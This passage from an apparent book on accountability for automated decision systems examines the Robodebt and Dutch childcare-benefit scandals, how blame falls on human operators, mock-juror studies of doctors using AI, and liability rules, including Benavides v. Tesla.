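If the home-care agency satisfied every rule described above, including those that do not apply to it, Joan would have training, the power to enter her own figure, and protection if she used that power. The aid would still recommend ten hours because people in her district used to get ten. None of these laws requires the agency or the developer to show that past hours are a good measure of need.

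The AI Act comes nearest, because Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for. But the provider prepares that documentation for regulators and has no general duty to show it to Joan. The Act also requires that she be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations". A conscientious provider would tell her that past hours are a poor guide to need where carers were scarce, but a less conscientious one could describe how accurately the aid predicts past hours and claim to have done enough.

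Article 26(4) requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This might catch records that omitted a whole district, but the agency's records of past awards could be complete and correct. Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. An assessor who compared districts could discover the shortage of carers, but the assessment covers likely harms and does not require anyone to defend the choice of target.

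The evaluation in the Platform Work Directive has a similar limit. A delivery company that wants reliable couriers might score them by speed. Couriers in a hilly part of the city would then get low scores and fewer offers of work. The evaluation might well reveal this, but Article 10(3) does not oblige the company to stop using speed to measure reliability unless it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of somebody's rights.

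The right to contest a decision, under the GDPR or UK law, helps one person at a time. An applicant who challenges her ten hours may get 30, but the system will still recommend ten for the next applicant in the district.

Legislators could fix part of this with two simple requirements. Every reviewer's instructions would include a sentence stating what the system predicts, and the deployer would publish its reasons for using that quantity. The sentence might be enough for Joan, but probably not for the hospital doctors whom Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The published reasons would have been more useful at the hospital, because researchers elsewhere could have challenged them before it enrolled anyone.

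## What happens when staff object to the system itself?

Correcting one home-care award, whether through an appeal or an override, doesn't change the decision aid's rule. Suppose a district has 1,000 applicants a year, the aid gives 400 of them too few hours, and the reviewers have time to check 100 files picked at random. If they correct every bad award they find, they help about 40 people. The other 360 get too little care, and next year the aid makes another 400 bad awards. To help the 360, somebody has to change the rule or stop using the aid. The people who notice the fault often can't do either, so they have to persuade someone who can.

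Staff tried this in two government benefit systems, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands.

### Income averaging in Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, began a scheme called Robodebt to recover overpayments. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data or make predictions. Its most important rule was a simple division.

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a whole year. The software spread that sum evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as her actual income in each one.

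Take a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. A warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives $500 in each. Her income for the year is $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. At that income she would have been due only $50, so the software calculates a debt of

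13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

A 10% penalty brings this to $6,435. She owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2023). In 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand and found that just over 95% differed. The department therefore had evidence that the rule was wrong before it launched the scheme. Green's approval procedure would have required it to publish that sort of evidence.

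Ministers wanted savings, and according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government expected a package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Compliance officers had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Reviewing them at the old pace would have taken more than 43 years, so the savings depended on doing without the officers.

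Those officers used to read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, a letter told the recipient to explain the discrepancy online, and Human Services deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off it. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters could ask about earnings from five years earlier. About 60% of people in the 2015 trials did not respond. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

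In 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, brought back a manual step before the software could average anyone's income. But the rule stayed the same, and the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years.

### Who objected, and what happened

Staff first objected before the scheme existed. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 an official there strongly advised his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against the plan, and the department sent its objections to Human Services in writing. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that another official drafted an email warning that the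 proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income", but the wording was later softened.

Human Services kept the plan but changed how it described it. The lawyers' objection seems mainly to have shown the department which words would cause trouble. Mark Withnell, a senior manager, removed the references to averaging and to new legislation from a draft briefing for Scott Morrison, the minister for Social Services. The final briefing did tell Morrison that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet's budget committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed". The committee approved it.

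The Royal Commission accepted that Wilson did not know averaging would go ahead. It also concluded that she avoided asking too closely how the scheme could work without averaging, because Human Services was resisting her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal.

Objections continued after the launch. The table gives the Royal Commission's findings, except for Taylor's retirement, which The Canberra Times reported.

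| Who objected | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, 2016–17 | Her supervisor, a staff help desk, her directors, then an email to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell | Campbell did not engage with her concerns, and Taylor retired in mid-2017 |
| The acting head of Human Services, January 2017 | A request for legal advice on averaging | Campbell told staff to stop responding to it |
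| In-house lawyers at Human Services, January 2017 | Internal advice that contained only weak arguments for averaging | The chief counsel never told executives in writing how weak the arguments were |
| Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, 2017–18 | Requests for outside legal advice, a folder of all the advice so far, and reminders to managers | A law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |

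A former employee told the Royal Commission that whenever he and other front-line staff raised concerns, managers answered that the system "was working as intended", according to The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. That was partly true. The software had many technical faults, but its designers intended it to average people's incomes, and the staff were objecting to the averaging.

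Riotact (2023) reports that many employees who wrote to the Royal Commission stayed anonymous because they feared repercussions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that disasters such as the Challenger explosion had a similar history. People in the organisation knew about the danger beforehand, but incentives and a culture of "no bad news" kept others from acting on it.

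Outside checks also failed. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked Social Services for its legal advice. One of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice had just written new advice that supported averaging as a "last resort". The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that a colleague's pressure had influenced it. Social Services sent the Ombudsman only the new advice. When he pressed for more, officials also sent the 2014 advice, with a false explanation of why the two differed. In April he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was legal. This looks like agency laundering, although they shifted responsibility to a watchdog rather than a machine.

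Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services complied with those rulings in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, which made them easier to ignore. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where a judgment could have ended averaging altogether. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and this helped to protect the use of averaging.

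A second recipient, Deanna Amato, also sued. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November, almost five years after the first legal warning, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

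### Findings against the officials

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report included a sealed chapter referring several people to other bodies. The New Daily (2024) reports that the public service commissioner received 16 cases. Twelve officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. According to SBS, the published findings named only Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon. Campbell had committed 12 breaches, including failing to seek legal advice and failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints.

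The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, concluded that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman. The commission cleared Campbell, Morrison and two others of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), all the investigations recommended in the sealed chapter were complete by the time it became public.

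Wilson objected to averaging in January 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two years later she intentionally left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first reply to the Ombudsman. Her objection reflects well on her conduct in 2015, but it also shows that she knew what information the Ombudsman was missing.

The two commissions disagreed about Morrison. The sealed chapter, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), said that he had failed in his ministerial responsibility to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed. The anti-corruption commission did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. AAP reports that Morrison said he had relied on his department's advice. The commissions differed partly because they asked different questions, since a minister can fail to supervise a proposal without being dishonest. But they also disagreed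 about what he should have noticed. He seems to have had good enough reason to ask what had changed, because he had signed a briefing that called for new legislation and, a few weeks later, took a proposal to Cabinet that said none was needed.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Robodebt's staff could at least see the arithmetic they were objecting to, but reviewers in the Netherlands had less information. The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and checks claims later. From 2013 it used a risk model that, unlike Robodebt, learned from past cases. Officials manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They had to guess what to look for. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use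 of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Some of the harm had causes other than the model. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents, including a few hundred families who used the same childminding agency. Under the administration's reading of the law, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of her own contribution could owe all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this rule until October 2019, so until then even a reviewer who understood the risk score perfectly would have had to apply the rule.

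In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted reprehensibly towards the parents in the childminding case and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in late 2020. That December a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts.

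The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The state offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each. It had set aside about half a billion euros for compensation in 2020, and the cost has since risen to several billion. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of that compensation.

Her memo had much the same result as the Australian advice of 2014. Both warnings came from lawyers whose job was to give them, and both reached people who could have acted. Unlike Robodebt's simple rule, the Dutch risk score was opaque, but in both countries a clear explanation of the fault was not enough to prompt action.

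### The problem of many hands

Many people contributed to Robodebt. Two compliance officials developed the idea, Withnell reworded the proposal, Morrison took it to Cabinet, a lawyer wrote a convenient opinion and thousands of employees dealt with the results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article. Because many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible.

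Thompson rejects blaming whoever is at the top. This gives the public somebody to dismiss, but a minister may know less than the manager who wrote the misleading sentence. Thompson also rejects blaming the organisation as a whole, or everyone in it equally, because that treats Taylor and Withnell alike. Thompson would instead ask what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. She is not excused because someone else would have done the same thing, since that person would then have been responsible in her place.

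Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes a related paradox in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). The more people share responsibility for something, the less each of them seems to have. This is wrong if it means that they divide a fixed amount of blame. If ten officials knowingly pass on a false document, each has deceived the reader, and none is only a tenth as dishonest as someone who does it alone.

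Bovens also distinguishes several views of what a responsible official is loyal to, including her superiors, her own conscience, her colleagues, her profession and her fellow citizens. The lawyer who wrote the 2017 advice gave her colleagues what they wanted, so she may have looked responsible by the standard of loyalty to the department. She was not responsible by the standards of her profession if the Royal Commission was right that she probably knew the advice was wrong. Bovens gives most weight to officials' duties as citizens, but argues that institutions must make it reasonably safe to act on them.

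His point about safety matters when judging an official's failure to act. As with Omar, the home-care reviewer who would lose his job for refusing to sign, we have to weigh the harm against what the official would have lost by acting. When many people contributed to the harm, it also matters how much one person's action could have achieved.

### Objecting internally

An internal objection is usually the easiest option and can stop a bad policy before it hurts anyone. It also creates a record, so the people who receive it cannot later say that nobody told them. Almost anyone who understands the fault and can report it without serious risk is therefore to blame if they keep quiet. The duty to object is stronger for in-house lawyers and senior managers, who are paid to give such advice, than for a clerk on a short contract.

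A single objection may not be enough. Social Services objected in January 2015, and by March the proposal no longer contained the disputed words. A deputy secretary who had called the plan unlawful should have asked how it now worked. Asking would have taken one email, so the failure to ask is hard to excuse.

Lumley did far more. She asked for outside advice, was refused, asked again, collected the documents and reminded her managers. It would be unreasonable to blame her for their inaction. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Social Services finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had decided not to. It also recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it. The rule on drafts would have helped Lumley more than an invitation to speak up, because she had already spoken up and her managers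 could put off acting.

### Refusing the task

An official who refuses to take part stops contributing to the harm, but she may not reduce it. At its peak, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. A compliance officer who refused to work on 20 of the resulting cases would have affected one in a thousand, and a colleague would probably have taken over her files. When the software raised a debt without any officer's involvement, she had nothing to refuse. A stop-work authority like the one on offshore platforms would help only if it let her pause the software as well as her own work.

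Refusal has more effect when the organisation needs a particular person's contribution. Social Services needed a legal opinion to show the Ombudsman. If its lawyer had declined to change her earlier view, the department would have had to find another lawyer willing to disagree with her or admit that it had no legal support. Refusing might have damaged her career, but thousands of people were facing false debts. She had much stronger reasons to refuse than an officer whom the department could replace the same day.

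Being replaceable does not make the officer blameless. If she knows that a debt is false and demands the money anyway, she wrongs the person who receives the demand. But the risk of dismissal is a better excuse for her than for a senior official. Like Omar, she also has options short of open refusal, such as asking the employer for payslips. Taylor's long correspondence with her superiors is another example of what junior staff can do.

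### Disclosing the fault

Disclosure means taking the problem to someone outside the chain of command, such as an ombudsman, a member of parliament or a journalist. The risks vary greatly. A public servant who leaks legal advice to the press may be dismissed or prosecuted, but answering an official investigator truthfully is part of the job. The officials who misled the Ombudsman only had to send him a document he had requested and describe it honestly, and refusing to do that is much harder to excuse than refusing to leak.

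How much disclosure would have achieved is less certain. By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the government responded by attacking its critics and continuing the scheme. The Ombudsman had the 2014 advice by March and still did not question the legality of averaging in his report. But the advice came to him with a false explanation, and the public never saw it. Proof that the government's own lawyers had warned against averaging would have been much harder to dismiss than another complaint from a recipient.

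An official who has tried every internal route, has good evidence and sees serious harm continuing should take her evidence to an independent investigator, if the law protects her for doing so. She may be blameworthy if she doesn't. Without that protection, disclosure would mean risking her livelihood for strangers. People rightly admire those who do this, but it is too much to demand of everyone.

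### Resigning

Taylor left in mid-2017, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. An official who leaves quietly avoids further involvement but loses her income, and her department loses one of the people most likely to object, which may make the policy easier to run. Resignation is more useful when the official is senior enough for the public to notice and gives her reasons. If the head of either department had resigned in early 2017 and said that the scheme had no legal basis, ministers would have struggled to keep describing averaging as routine.

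By contrast, the Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 to accept political responsibility for harm that had already happened, not to stop a policy it opposed.

An official who stays is not usually to blame if she keeps objecting and takes no part in the wrong. Many officials say they can do more good from inside, and some are right. Wilson could have made that argument in 2015, when her department was still resisting the plan. In March 2017 the department gave the Ombudsman a false account of its own legal advice, and by then she could have made the argument only by pointing to something she was doing to stop the scheme.

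## Who is blamed and who pays when the decision is wrong?

MIT Technology Review distinguishes between who deserves the blame when an algorithm causes harm and who gets it. Courts also have to decide who pays. The three answers can all differ. For example, a newspaper might blame a doctor who did nothing wrong, while the hospital's insurer compensates the patient. The commissions that made findings against Robodebt's officials could read years of internal emails and legal advice, but after most failures the public has only a news report and perhaps the name of the person who was operating the system.

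### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who often absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over while the technology keeps its reputation. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force. Elish studied how the press and official reports assign blame, mainly in the United States, and not how courts assign liability.

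One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. On this type of Airbus, the controls send the pilots' instructions to a computer, which normally overrides any that would take the plane outside safe limits. During the flight, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that measurement, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves, and the computer stopped enforcing some of the limits.

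One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and the plane began to stall. The remedy for a stall is to point the nose down. At one point, one pilot was pushing forward while another pulled back, and neither knew it, because the controls do not let one pilot feel what the other is doing. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated its reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

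French investigators blamed a combination of the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft, the training and the crew's responses. American headlines focused on the crew. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks the rules make this kind of blame likely. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flight hours monitoring automated Airbuses, which probably left them worse at flying by hand.

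### When the operator deserves it

Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. They made a mistake, but they were probably panicking and the warnings discouraged the right response, so they seem to deserve much less blame than a crew that understood the warning and ignored it. An operator deserves blame if she could recognise the problem and correct it without unreasonable sacrifice, as Ruth could at the home-care agency.

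Even when an operator deserves blame, others may deserve it too. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television show. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. If the police were right about the show, the driver deserved blame, and so did the people who relied on her to stay alert while she had nothing to do.

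When assigning blame, it helps to ask how many other people would have failed in the same position. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (2026) mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. A manufacturer who knows that figure can expect such crashes. Each driver may still be somewhat at fault, but the manufacturer can prevent far more crashes than any one driver can.

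Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain. The news also broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already put the fault on the manufacturer.

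A system with a misspecified objective resembles both cases. Like the Airbus, it does what its designers intended, so a journalist looking for a malfunction will find none and will be left with the person who signed off on the decision. But as with the Therac-25, the harm usually emerges slowly. Obermeyer and colleagues blamed the algorithm's target, not the doctors. The doctors might have fared worse if people had first heard of the algorithm through a report of one patient's death that named the physician who had not enrolled her.

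### Delegation and punishment

A manager who wants to avoid blame might hand an unpopular decision to someone else. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether this works. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with one player A, one player B and two players C. Each group had 20 points to divide, worth about $2.40 each. A fair division gave everyone 5 points. An unfair one gave A and B 9 points each and left each C with 1. Player A could choose a division or delegate the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards one of the Cs, picked at random, could pay a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

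When A chose the unfair division, the Cs took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose the unfair division, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating therefore reduced A's punishment by about 69%, although A could have guaranteed a fair result. Players seem to have expected this, since 56% of the As delegated when the Cs could punish, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating also had the highest expected earnings for A, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one.

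In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would produce the unfair division 40% of the time. The Cs took 2.98 points from an A whose die produced the unfair division and 4.64 from an A who chose it directly. The die reduced the punishment by about 36%, roughly half as much as a human delegate did.

An agency that gives a reviewer the final signature resembles A delegating to B, so these results suggest that observers would blame the reviewer. A doctor who lets software decide is more like A using the die, and would still take most of the blame. The comparison with the die is loose, because people may credit the software with medical knowledge, which they wouldn't do with a die. Patients might be more forgiving of a doctor who trusted a respected system, or less forgiving if they think she should have used her own judgment.

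The B players also had a free choice and profited from being unfair, so punishing them was reasonable. Joan cannot see the fault in her decision aid, so she has no such free choice, and she does not profit. The experiment does not show whether observers would excuse her if they knew that.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that suggests they should. It gives each person a share of responsibility equal to

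share = increase in the probability of the bad outcome that the person caused ÷ sum of all such increases

Suppose observers think an applicant has a 10% chance of getting too little care before the agency adopts its decision aid and a 40% chance afterwards. Ruth then signs a low award, which raises the chance to 100%. The agency raised the chance by 30 percentage points and Ruth raised it by 60, so the agency has a third of the responsibility and Ruth has two-thirds. If Joan has so much work that she approves everything, her signature doesn't change the probability, and the agency has all the responsibility.

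This measure predicted punishment in the experiments better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. But observers can apply it sensibly only if they know how much freedom the reviewer had, which a signature doesn't show.

### Doctors in front of mock jurors

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had injured a patient. Each person read one of four versions, in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected it.

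When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice and providing standard care than for accepting it. Whether or not the software is pursuing the right goal, a doctor who wants to avoid liability would conclude that following it is safe when it agrees with normal practice and less dangerous than she might have feared when it does not.

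Radiologists face a slightly different problem, because software can flag something they looked at and dismissed. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Their 1,334 American participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

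| What participants learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When a radiologist missed a problem, an AI that had found it made her legal position clearly worse than having no AI, while an AI that had also missed it did not significantly improve her position. In the brain-bleed case, overruling a correct alarm raised her chance of losing the lawsuit by about 30% compared with having no AI. So a radiologist who thinks an alarm is false has a personal reason to follow it anyway. This added legal risk works like the extra penalty for mistaken departures in McLaughlin and Spiess's model,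 and it should likewise make radiologists follow the AI too often, leading to more scans and more worried patients.

Telling jurors how often the alarms are false reduced that penalty considerably for the brain bleed, but the smaller reduction for cancer could be due to chance. A hospital could therefore help its radiologists by recording false alarms. When the objective is misspecified, though, the published error rate may mislead a jury. The software that ranked patients by cost had a respectable error rate in predicting cost, so a doctor who overruled it would have looked foolish.

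The participants in both studies read short scenarios alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and most malpractice disputes never reach a jury. But doctors and insurers decide what to do partly based on what they think a jury would say, so even a slightly inaccurate picture of jurors can affect patients.

### Four rules for one injury

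Suppose a man who cannot turn himself in bed needs 30 hours of care a week. The agency's decision aid recommends 10 hours because people in his district used to get 10, and a reviewer approves the recommendation. He develops pressure sores, and treating them costs $100,000. Four kinds of legal rule would handle his claim differently. The example ignores any immunity a public agency might have.

| Rule | Who pays | What the man must prove | Effect on a reviewer who refuses |
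|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of the decision-maker | The reviewer, or usually her employer on her behalf | A careful reviewer would not have signed, and the low award caused the sores | Safer if the evidence was in the file, riskier if courts treat the aid's advice as normal practice |
| Fault of the deployer | The agency | The agency was careless in choosing, testing or staffing the aid, and this caused the sores | Safer in court, but her recorded objections become evidence against her employer |
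| Product liability | The developer | The aid was defective, and the defect caused the sores | Safer, since the developer will blame whoever followed the advice |
| Liability without fault | The agency, or a fund that agencies pay into | The low award caused the sores | Little direct effect, but the agency gains from every correct refusal |

The first rule works for Ruth, who knew about the problem, but it fails for Joan. A careful person in her position would also have signed, so the man gets nothing. In home care, a reviewer can usually avoid lawsuits by awarding more hours, since extra care seldom injures anyone. A doctor has no similarly safe choice, because she can injure a patient either by ordering a treatment or by withholding it.

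Omar, whose manager would dismiss him for refusing, gains little from any of the rules. A court might treat the threat of dismissal as evidence that the agency was careless, which would help the injured man, but Omar would still need employment law to protect his job.

The second and fourth rules differ in what the agency owes after it improves. Suppose low awards cause ten such injuries a year, costing $1 million in total, and three extra reviewers would prevent half of them for $210,000 in total. If the agency never has to pay for the injuries, hiring the reviewers only adds to its expenses. If it has to pay for careless management, it should hire them, because it could then argue that it was no longer careless. The five people still injured might get nothing. If it has to pay even when it isn't at fault, it should also hire them, because this saves $500,000 in compensation, but it still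 owes the other five people $500,000.

Liability without fault is especially useful when the objective is wrong, because the injured person doesn't need to identify the problem. Few patients could afford an analysis like the one that exposed the hospital algorithm. The agency, which has the data, would have to either find out why its awards keep injuring people or continue paying compensation.

The disadvantage is that the agency would also pay when it had chosen a sound system and staffed it properly. It might then abandon a system that helps most applicants. The rule would also have to cover decisions that reviewers make themselves. If liability without fault applied only to automated awards, an agency could avoid it by having a person retype each figure.

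### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts can also combine these rules by dividing fault among several parties, as a Miami jury did in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

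Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). They awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. If the $42.6 million in compensatory damages is a 33% share, the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

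The plaintiffs said the car did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. Tesla blamed McGee, the driver. That strategy had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. But the victims in Benavides were bystanders, a difference noted in Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). The difference matters for decision aids too, because patients and benefit applicants, like the bystanders, neither chose the system nor misused it.

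A group of business associations supports Tesla's appeal. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three features were not standard in 2019 and that the plaintiffs identified no car from that year that would have prevented the crash. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause cars to stop for hazards that aren't there. These objections are serious against the claim about automatic braking but weaker against the complaint that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads where it was unsafe, since a precaution can be reasonable even if it is rarely used.

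The associations also warn that such verdicts will deter companies from introducing safety technology. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages better products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are plausible, and a single verdict cannot show which is larger.

The jury put most of the blame on McGee without excusing Tesla, but its division of fault does not provide a method for dividing blame in other cases. The fault percentages also had a limited effect on the amount Tesla owed, because 82% of it was punitive damages.

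Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The effect of that limit depends on which damages the court multiplies. Tesla argued in a 2025 motion that the court should use only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would cap the punitive award at about $128 million. Tripling the full compensatory damages would raise the cap to $387 million, and the jury's $200 million punitive award would stand.

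In September the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November that Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside.

### Whether a wrong objective is a defect

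Product law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its design, from a design defect, where the design itself is unsafe. Judge Bloom dismissed the manufacturing claim in Benavides before trial, as WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* notes, and let the jury consider the design claim. A wrong objective can only be a design defect, because every copy of the software pursues it. Kroll and colleagues describe the same distinction in engineering between verification, which checks whether the developers built the system right, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system. The hospital algorithm would have passed verification but failed validation.

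Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, a plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unsafe. Applied to the hospital algorithm, this test would give the patients a fairly strong argument, because the developer could have predicted chronic conditions from the same data.

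The developer could point out that Florida law requires a design to be judged by the technical knowledge available when the product was made, and that the Society of Actuaries then compared such algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The patients could answer that judging algorithms this way was a custom, and that nobody needed a scientific discovery to check whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

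Under the other test, a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. If the consumer is the hospital, the result depends on what the developer sold it. A hospital that knowingly bought a cost forecast got what it expected, and the fault lies in using that forecast to measure need. If the developer advertised the score as a measure of need, the hospital can say the product failed. Marketing mattered in Benavides for a similar reason.

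Even if the defect were clear, a patient might fail to prove causation. She would have to show that a better score would have won her a place in the programme, and that the place would have prevented her injury. The published figures describe groups, so a court could not use them to determine which patients would have stayed out of hospital. American courts have also disagreed about whether software by itself is a product. The man with pressure sores would find causation easier to prove, since a panel could establish what care he needed and doctors could explain what happens to a patient who is not turned.

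### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A company might otherwise try to escape all four rules with this argument.

The law applies to both developers and deployers, so it removes one way of exploiting a supposed responsibility gap, but it doesn't make anyone liable. An injured person still has to prove whatever the ordinary rules require, and the defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

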